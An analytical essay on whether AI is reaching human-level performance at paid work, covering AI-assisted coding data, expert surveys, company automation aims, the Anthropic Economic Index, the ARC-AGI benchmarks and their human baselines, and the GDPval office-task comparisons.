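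Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not account for all of it. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly distinguishable from zero. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which makes the exact effect hard to determine.

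The company as a whole now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If the company had kept the same level of human review, it would probably have slowed the rest of the work. Instead, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39 to about 21 per cent.

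This is the haircut example in a real company. The company didn't need the AI reviewers to be as good as people in order to rely on them, and He and colleagues did not show that they were. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But this measure misses many defects, and it can't show whether the code will be harder to maintain in a few years. If there are hidden problems, the company may have accepted a lower standard than it realises.

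### All tasks or all occupations?

AI researchers give very different forecasts for the automation of tasks and of jobs. AI Impacts has surveyed them four times. One question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asks the same about every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the first three rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts put the chance at 50 per cent:

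| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, there should be no occupation left that they can't do. For both questions, respondents were also told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines and any advantages that come from simply being human. Employers who are slow to adopt machines or customers who prefer human waiters therefore shouldn't explain the difference.

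Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know the reason. The two questions were worded slightly differently, since only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had also just answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

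Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which a machine would have a given chance of doing every task, and others gave the chance for a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the questions about tasks and occupations. The median expert in this analysis gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

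Bottlenecks might explain part of the gap if respondents take "tasks" to mean the separate pieces of work that AI is tested on, and "occupations" to mean everything a worker does, including coordinating those pieces and dealing with problems. It would then make sense to expect occupations to take longer. But coordinating work and fixing problems are tasks too, so the question about tasks, read literally, already covers them.

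## Is AI in fact built to do human jobs?

The defence of human level as a target starts from the claim that developers build AI to do jobs that people now do. Some developers say this is their aim. But companies also build AI for tasks that nobody is paid to do, and many customers use it to help with their work rather than to do it for them. Whether companies should try to replace workers is a separate question. Some economists think companies are trying to, and consider it a mistake.

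### What the companies say

The best-known statement of this aim is in OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that only help a worker, and "outperform" excludes systems that only match people. The definition doesn't mention how a system thinks or whether it can do anything people aren't paid for. It sets a higher standard than Nilsson's employment test.

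OpenAI's recent statements emphasise helping people. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he leaves out the charter's definition of AGI in terms of work and writes about empowering people to achieve their goals. Elsewhere OpenAI says that AI should increase people's capabilities. These statements are compatible with the charter, because AI can empower some people by doing the work of others. For example, a shopkeeper who uses AI to do her accounts can do more than before, but her accountant loses a client.

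For a while, a lot of money depended on when AGI arrived. The agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 required OpenAI to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's exclusive rights also depended on AGI's arrival. The announcement did not define AGI. Before the agreement, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

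These terms lasted six months, until the companies amended the agreement in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), up to a total cap. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. The companies say the new terms are more predictable, which is easy to believe because a fixed end date doesn't need a panel to verify it.

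Mechanize, a start-up founded in April 2025, is much more direct than OpenAI about replacing workers. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) states its aim as "the full automation of the economy". It measures the potential market by what workers earn, which is about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. This probably overstates what sellers of AI could earn, because competition between them would push down the price of automated work, but it shows that the company wants to automate the work people are now paid to do.

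Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, starting with software engineering, and sells them to leading AI laboratories. A model in one of these workplaces receives an assignment, such as fixing a bug in a program. A grader scores the result, and the laboratory uses the score as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Mechanize's sales are better evidence than a mission statement that AI is being built to do human jobs, because they show that laboratories pay for training material modelled on those jobs.

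AI companies are also automating their own work. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means doing a task from start to finish under human supervision. More than 90 per cent of the work was either led by Claude or done by Claude and people together.

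### Tasks that were nobody's job

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists can't tell how a protein will fold by reading its sequence, so they find out by experiment, which can take months or years. AlphaFold's developers therefore judged it by how closely its predictions matched experimental results. Comparing it with people would have been useless, because without experiments they would have scored close to zero.

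Other systems do work that people could do but no employer would pay them to do. A clerk could recognise spam, for example, but nobody would hire one to open every email. The practical defence does not apply to these systems, because there is no worker for them to replace.

Chatbots are harder to classify. In February 2026, 42 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website, were personal and another 12 per cent were coursework, according to the March edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). So more than half were not part of anyone's job. Some may still have replaced paid work, since people who ask about their symptoms or investments might otherwise have paid a doctor or an adviser. But a student who asks for an explanation at midnight probably would not have paid a tutor instead.

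The premise that AI is built to do human jobs is true of an important part of the industry but not of AI in general. Even a laboratory that wants to automate jobs usually sells a general model, and its customers decide how to use it.

### Do people delegate or collaborate?

The Anthropic Economic Index tries to measure how much of their work people hand over. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) explains that the researchers use Claude itself to classify transcripts. Claude sorts conversations into five patterns, which the index combines into two groups:

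- Automation means that the user contributes little. The user either gives a single instruction ("translate this document") or asks for a result and sends back corrections ("make it more casual").
- Augmentation means that the user works with Claude, by developing a piece of work together, having Claude check it, or learning something.

On Claude.ai, augmentation and automation are nearly equal. Augmentation's share was 52 per cent in November 2025 and 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate much more. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic (2025) classified 77 per cent of their use as automation.

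By February 2026 automation had fallen sharply in this business channel, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the index classifies workflows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits a job into many small requests, and the index labels each one separately. If Claude Code makes 50 requests to build one feature, the index counts 50 pieces of work. The decline is therefore weak evidence that businesses have started to delegate less.

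In its main text, the June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than giving an overall share of automation. Claude scores 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat products. About two thirds of the difference arises because people hand over more of the work on the same kind of task. A blog post, for example, takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat conversation but one human prompt in the median Claude Code session.

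Better models do not fully explain this. When the researchers compared only conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model families, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. Product design therefore seems to affect whether people collaborate or delegate, although people may also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate.

Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it could benefit from either finding. A high share of augmentation reassures workers and politicians, while a high share of automation appeals to employers who want to save on wages. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, because only Anthropic has the transcripts. The data also don't cover the use of other companies' models.

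An even larger problem is that the index classifies conversations, not jobs. If a lawyer tells Claude to translate a letter, that counts as automation, though she keeps her job and may just finish earlier. Augmentation, meanwhile, can put people out of work. Suppose an agency has ten translators who each translate 10 pages a day, and a tool that works alongside them doubles their speed. If customers still want 100 pages a day, the agency needs only five translators. If lower prices raise demand to 240 pages, it needs 12. Whether the tool replaces anyone depends on how much more translation customers buy, which the transcripts don't show.

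For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They also described 100 internal tools in detail, and Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that 80 of these automated tasks that people used to do by hand. Only two companies said that AI had eliminated a role and that someone had lost a job as a result. The researchers chose the businesses for variety from among Anthropic's customers, so the numbers may not hold for businesses in general. The interviews do suggest that AI can substitute for workers a company would otherwise have hired, even when all its current employees find it helpful.

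Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose, while junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The remaining employees are more productive and harder to do without, which looks like augmentation, but applicants for junior jobs may experience it as substitution.

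### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that developers should put less effort into imitating people and more into extending what people can do. He accepts that human-like AI could greatly raise productivity, but he worries mainly about bargaining power.

Suppose a worker using a machine produces $100 of output an hour, and neither can produce anything without the other. The employer has to pay enough to keep someone in the job, and workers who are hard to replace can demand a large part of the $100. Then suppose a new machine can produce the same output alone for $20 an hour. No employer will pay a worker more than $20 for that output, however skilled the worker is. The other $80 goes to the machine's owner or to customers through lower prices. This becomes a trap if it happens across the economy, because most people then depend on those who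 own the machines and may struggle to change the arrangement through politics, since withholding their labour no longer gives them leverage.

Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating human work limits what AI can create. He imagines that Daedalus, an inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had all the clay pots and horse-drawn carts they wanted without working, but no antibiotics or aircraft. Most of the rise in living standards since then came from things that nobody in ancient Greece could make.

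Brynjolfsson argues that companies choose automation even when augmentation is better because technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo make a related argument about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but hardly raise productivity. Self-service checkouts are a common example, since the customer does much of the cashier's work. Older waves of automation also destroyed jobs, but they raised output a great deal and came with new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo fear that AI will bring job losses without enough growth in output or enough new tasks.

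Taxes can make so-so automation profitable. Suppose an employer pays a worker $40 for a task plus $12 in payroll tax, and an untaxed machine does the same task for $48. The employer saves $4 by switching. But the $12 was only a transfer to the government, and if the worker finds no other job, $48 of resources has gone into a task the worker could already do. Taxing labour and machines equally would remove this incentive, though companies could still replace workers when the machine is cheaper before tax.

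Translators and junior programmers are a problem for this advice because a tool can augment some workers and still weaken the position of others. Building only tools that collaborate with people would therefore not guarantee anyone's bargaining power. In the $100 example, a worker is protected because the output can't be produced without someone like them, and designing the machine as an assistant doesn't ensure that this stays true.

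### Larger gains, and no choice?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, defends full automation by comparing two ways to clean rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps a person, but each room still needs someone in it, so the number of people limits how many rooms can be cleaned at once. A thousand robots that work without people can clean a thousand rooms at once.

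They also expect AI to automate the industries that produce innovation, and so to bring new medical cures and inventions. This answers Brynjolfsson's story of Daedalus, although they do not mention it. Robots that only made clay pots would never have discovered antibiotics, but robots that did everything a scientist does might have. The story is therefore a stronger argument against automating routine work than against automating research.

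Larger total gains do not answer the objection about bargaining power, however. A working paper from the Anthropic Institute models three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, which its economists stress are not forecasts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) gives the figures. In the extreme scenario, AI automates about half of all cognitive work, and total output is 32.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI. The share of income that goes to labour falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. If output without AI is 100 and labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60 per cent, total labour income is

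132.4 × 0.452 ≈ 59.8

compared with 60 without AI. The economy grows by almost a third and workers as a group get none of it. They also fare very differently from each other. Wages for cognitive work end up 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and wages for other work 33.6 per cent higher.

In the milder "substantial" scenario, output is 8.3 per cent higher and labour's share is 56.1 per cent, so by the same calculation total labour income rises by about 1.3 per cent. Workers do slightly better than in the extreme scenario, although output rises much less. The comparison does not isolate the effect of full automation, because the extreme scenario also assumes that AI does more work overall. The government could also compensate workers from the larger output in the extreme scenario. The paper considers transfers worth roughly 9 per cent of GDP, but says transfers on that scale "have no precedent".

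Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no real choice between automation and augmentation, because somebody will build whatever is most useful. Their evidence is that independent inventors often make the same discovery at nearly the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could take its place. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

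Critics dispute the determinism. A point-by-point reply on the Cosmos Institute's blog says that people have steered technology before, and calls for powerful AI that keeps a place for humans, as an AI equivalent of renewable energy. Jan Kulveit objects in a forum post that humanity may become better at acting together, and that a civilisation that acts deliberately could choose among technologies.

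The comparison with nuclear power helps the critics. By the founders' own test, people can hold back a technology if a substitute works nearly as well. If AI that assists people brought most of the gains of AI that replaces them, governments could restrict replacement without losing much. The claim that full automation is inevitable therefore depends on its gains being much larger than those of AI that assists people. Simultaneous inventions do not show this, because they are evidence about what people discover, and much weaker evidence about how quickly companies use a discovery or who receives the income. Even if full automation eventually came, a delay of 30 years would matter a great deal to people working now. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the argument, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

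None of this makes the factual premise false, since Brynjolfsson's warning would have little point if companies were not trying to imitate human work. But if they took his advice, closeness to human level would be the wrong measure. Suppose a job has two parts, and a worker scores 9 out of 10 on one and 3 on the other. Tool A scores 8 and 4, while tool B scores 2 and 8. Tool A looks closer to human level because its average is higher and its scores are much more like the worker's. But if the worker and the tool each do the part they are better at, together they score 9 and 4 with tool A, and 9 and 8 with tool B.

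## Do tests designed for humans measure the same thing in an AI?

The bar exam tests whether law graduates know legal rules and can apply them to short written cases. It doesn't test whether they can keep track of a client's case for six months, notice that a witness has left something out, or admit that a question is beyond them. Examiners can leave these skills out because people who know enough law to pass usually have them already or can learn them on the job.

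Psychologists call a test valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusions that people draw from them. A test can be valid for one group and not for another. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who pass the bar exam can also manage a case for six months. Passing is then good evidence that a person can do this. But a language model can learn the law from textbooks and old exam questions without ever managing a case, so we can't apply the 95 per cent figure to it. If the model passes, we know that it can answer bar exam questions, but we still have to test whether it can manage a case.

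Tests can mislead even when all the test-takers are people. The blog essay *Turing tests in Chinese rooms* (2019) observes that native speakers of English often miss full marks on English proficiency tests and sometimes do worse than learners. Learners have practised the tests, while native speakers can imagine unusual contexts that the test-writers did not expect. The essay concludes that an AI that beats people on a test of language or reasoning has not outperformed them at the task itself. This goes too far, because a high score on an imperfect test is still some evidence of ability, though how strong that evidence is depends on how the AI got the score.

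### What a system can do and what it does

A low score can be misleading too. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that researchers have long used for infants and animals. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. For example, someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

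Babies may drop their favourite toys because they don't know that things fall, or simply because they have poor control of their hands. To find out, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. They seemed to know something about gravity that wasn't evident from how they handled toys.

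Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

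Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. Some image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle", while people see only bars and swirls. But these classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer that the picture looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices matched the machine's more often than chance would predict.

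In another case, a difference between people and machines remained after these checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple drawings. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks had the same two possible answers, and the limits of human eyesight could not explain why people did better. The result concerns networks of that period, not current AI models, but it shows that a fair comparison can also favor people.

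The distinction would be useless if people could excuse any failure by blaming the test conditions. Anyone who blames a condition for a machine's failure should show that the machine does better without it, as the babies did.

### Two opposite mistakes

Passing a test doesn't show that a machine has every ability a pass would imply in a human. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite medical tests in which AI models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the test. A doctor who answered correctly without the necessary information would probably be guessing, but a model may have found a pattern in the questions that gives away the answer. Its score then wouldn't measure medical reasoning.

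The opposite mistake is to deny that a machine has an ability because it doesn't behave like a person. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of this. "Auxiliary oversight" means missing an ability because something incidental, such as an unclear instruction or a limit on answer length, made the machine perform badly. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means denying that a method shows genuine competence just because people don't use it. If a program adds numbers by an unfamiliar method that works for every pair of numbers, it can add. If the method fails for long numbers, that is a real limitation, whether or not people use the same method.

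Critics can also compare the machine with imagined people who perform better than any real ones, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that researchers have been very sceptical about machines' performance but have hardly questioned how they choose and score the humans. For example, a critic might say that a model doesn't really understand physics because it makes mistakes on unfamiliar problems, although most people who have studied physics make such mistakes too.

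Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question whether researchers should test language models on benchmarks made for people. With tests made for machines, researchers could look for failures that an examiner of people would not think of. But such tests would not show how a model compares with a person, which an employer choosing between the two needs to know.

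### Which people set the standard?

"Human level" can refer to different people, and *Pathways to AGI* notes that some comparisons are even with the whole of humanity. Researchers who report a human baseline have to choose, and their choices vary widely. *VISTA* (2026) takes its human scores from studies of four sets of games and visual puzzles:

| Benchmark | People tested | What counts as the human score |
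|---|---|---|
| GameWorld | 2 computer science graduate students | The novice player's result |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Their accuracy |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | The median player's score |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | The median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level |

On GameWorld, "human level" therefore means the level of one graduate student, a novice. Another student might have scored much higher or lower, and one person's score is not enough to estimate how much scores vary.

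Human scores depend on the test conditions as well as on who takes the test. GameWorld allowed its two players 100 actions per task, the same as the AI agents. The ARC-AGI-3 researchers paid people $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. In response, some participants rushed through the games and gave up on the hard ones so they could try more easy ones. The researchers excluded these sessions because they thought the participants had misunderstood the incentive. The same people might have scored differently if they had been paid differently.

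*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical and biological weapons, asks developers to disclose how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them and how the human test differed from the AI's. It also asks them to justify using a human score other than the average, or a different measure from the one used for the AI. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. These disclosures let readers see what a claim of human-level performance means, though they can't determine which humans are the right comparison.

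### Puzzles that everyone can solve, but not every person

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are an attempt to avoid the problem with the bar exam. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge.

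The 100 per cent often given as the human score on these puzzles describes what a group can solve collectively. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested 407 people for the second version. Each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people, but only 66 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, or 75 per cent when the results were aggregated by puzzle. *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8 per cent of the puzzles in the first version's public sets were solved by at least one of the about ten people, recruited online, who tried each puzzle.

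The method of selection produces some of this gap. Suppose that each person has only a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, and ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 ≈ 0.62

If a test's designers kept every puzzle that at least two out of ten people solved, they would keep most puzzles that four out of five people fail. They could truthfully say that humans can solve every puzzle in the test, although a typical person would fail most of them.

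The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple computer games without instructions. Players have to discover what their actions do and what the goal is. About ten people tested each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. In total, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games, which ARC Prize uses to test AI, are harder.

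The AI's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as whether it finishes. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is

score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. There is a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. If people need 10 actions and an AI needs 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it needs 100 it scores 1 per cent. A total of 62.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that an AI solved 62.7 per cent of the levels. It could have solved all of them with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline each time.

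The baseline is also higher than an average person's performance, because it is the median among only those people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but most attempts end before the last level, so one would expect a figure well below 100.

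### One model, two scores

In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September, each obtained with different software connecting the model to the games. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard setup, which let it carry forward notes that it chose to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which also preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories so that it could keep using what it had learned.

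OpenAI had complained in July that the official setup made its models forget their plans after every move. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when its private reasoning was kept and its history compressed. Astra's results also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. It scored 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result under the Standard setup at maximum reasoning.

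The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people. Human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they were planning a moment earlier. A person who forgot every plan after each move would probably also do badly, even if they were just as good at working out the rules. ARC Prize defends the Standard setup on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. Astra's 62.7 per cent under that setup is the better figure for comparing it with other models tested in the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, instead compare Astra's 99.9 per cent under one setup with Sol's 7.8 per cent under the other.

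Some improvements from better software don't reveal an ability that the model already had. Researchers at Duke University built a setup around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the games. It raised the model's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent but left it at 0 on another. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that such gains may reflect the intelligence of the people who designed the software. Astra's extra memory, by contrast, is a general feature that helped it on private games.

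Training can create a similar problem. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard code for colours, such as 3 for green, although nobody had told it the code. The foundation considers this strong evidence that the model was trained on plenty of ARC data. Someone who has practised thousands of similar puzzles might score well without being unusually good at learning new things. This is partly why ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones.

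With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, but people were much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for a success. At the 42 per cent success rate on the public games, that is about $35 per solved game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. We might expect a person who quickly masters unfamiliar games to cope well in an unfamiliar workplace too, but someone would have to test separately whether Astra could.

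### Has AI already reached human-level intelligence?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026 by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argues that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once people make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric biases.

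They consider three levels of evidence, according to a University of California summary by Erika Johnson. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say leading language models have reached the first two, and they don't require the third because few humans reach it. This avoids the mistake Buckner describes of comparing machines with an idealised human.

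Chen and colleagues also say this is how we judge general intelligence in people. But when we judge people, we rely on the fact that tested and untested skills usually go together. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who replied briefly in Nature and at greater length online, deny that good test results show the same breadth in a machine. They say current models are brittle outside curated tests, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

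Better tests could settle the part of this disagreement that is about evidence. Researchers can change the wording of a question, remove necessary information or give a model a problem unlike any in its training. Months after Chen and colleagues' article, Astra succeeded at unfamiliar games, which is evidence against the claim that models can't handle novelty, at least when the rules are fixed. It is only weak evidence about how they cope with conflicting aims or changing rules.

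Other evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the small share of companies that report meaningful financial returns from AI. But a capable system may bring small returns if people still have to review its work, as happened with AI-written code. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount AI proofs of open mathematical problems because these mostly recombine existing techniques. Most people have never solved an open problem by any technique, so this objection sets a standard above human level.

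The two sides also disagree about the standard for general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that general intelligence originally meant robust, flexible and self-directed competence, and they count current models' lack of persistent goals against them. Legg and Hutter's definition, which they cite, supports their demand for success in a wide range of environments. But in its formula each environment supplies the goal, so an agent can score highly without any goals of its own. The formula also sets no score above which intelligence counts as general.

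Suppose a model could do everything a professional can do when asked, but never started anything by itself. It would have general intelligence if that means being able to do a wide range of things, but not if general intelligence also requires self-direction. People who use these different definitions could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model is generally intelligent.

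Their disagreement about how models reach their answers is partly about the evidence and partly about the standard for judging models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. If those confident answers are wrong more often than people's, the models are worse at the task by any reasonable standard. But it is mechanistic chauvinism to reject answers that are right just as often, and whose confidence is justified, because people would have reasoned differently.

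## How close is AI to doing paid human work?

Several groups now test AI on samples of paid work and compare its output with that of professionals, because a high exam score doesn't show whether a model can do a lawyer's job. In 2026 the best models did at least as well as professionals on about 85 per cent of the tasks in one test, but on only about 16 per cent of the projects in another.

### Office tasks judged side by side

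The higher figure comes from *GDPval*, a benchmark that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) developed at OpenAI. They started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of American GDP, and picked 44 occupations that consist mostly of computer work and have high total wages. Professionals in these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The model receives a request, usually with reference files, and has to return a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

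Other experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original test, 47.6 per cent. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

On this scale, human level is well below 100 per cent. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called 14 per cent of the comparisons a tie, each would be expected to win half of the rest, or 43 per cent, and so score 57 per cent for wins and ties together. GPT-5.5 therefore did considerably better than we would expect from a second professional of the same standard.

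There are some reasons to discount this result. Any two experts agreed on which product was better only 71 per cent of the time. They may also have recognised the AI's work, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's model, Grok, occasionally included its name in its work. OpenAI also designed the test and reports its own models' scores, although a competitor's model won the first round.

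It is also harder now than it was in April to tell how models compare with people on GDPval. When GPT-5.6 launched in July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave its results on GDPval-AA, a version run by another organisation, Artificial Analysis. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that GDPval-AA, in its original form, has an AI judge compare models' work only with other models' work, not with professionals' work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer Sol's work about four times out of five. That is a big improvement on GPT-5.5, but the scores don't show how often an expert would choose Sol's work over a person's.

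Another difficulty is that OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, so developers can practise on them. Mercor, a company that supplies AI laboratories with training data and tests, wrote more tasks in the same style and did not publish them. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6 per cent on the published tasks but 62.9 per cent on Mercor's extended set. Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6 to 65.3 per cent, and moved from last of the five listed models to first. If the new tasks were only harder, we would expect the models to stay in roughly the same order. The change of order suggests that some models' scores on the published tasks partly reflect familiarity with them, though a different mix of tasks could also explain it.

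### What an 85 per cent success rate is worth

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what an employer would save by trying the AI first and having a person redo the work whenever the result wasn't good enough. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one with the $40 worker. On average, a professional's work cost $361 per task and checking the AI's attempt cost $86. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, and the professional cost 474 times as much. But GPT-5 succeeded 39 per cent of the time, so after paying for checking and for redoing the failed tasks, the employer would save 15 per cent. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, the employer would lose money.

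At GPT-5.5's success rate, and with the same cost of checking, the average cost would be

86 + (1 − 0.849) × 361 ≈ $141

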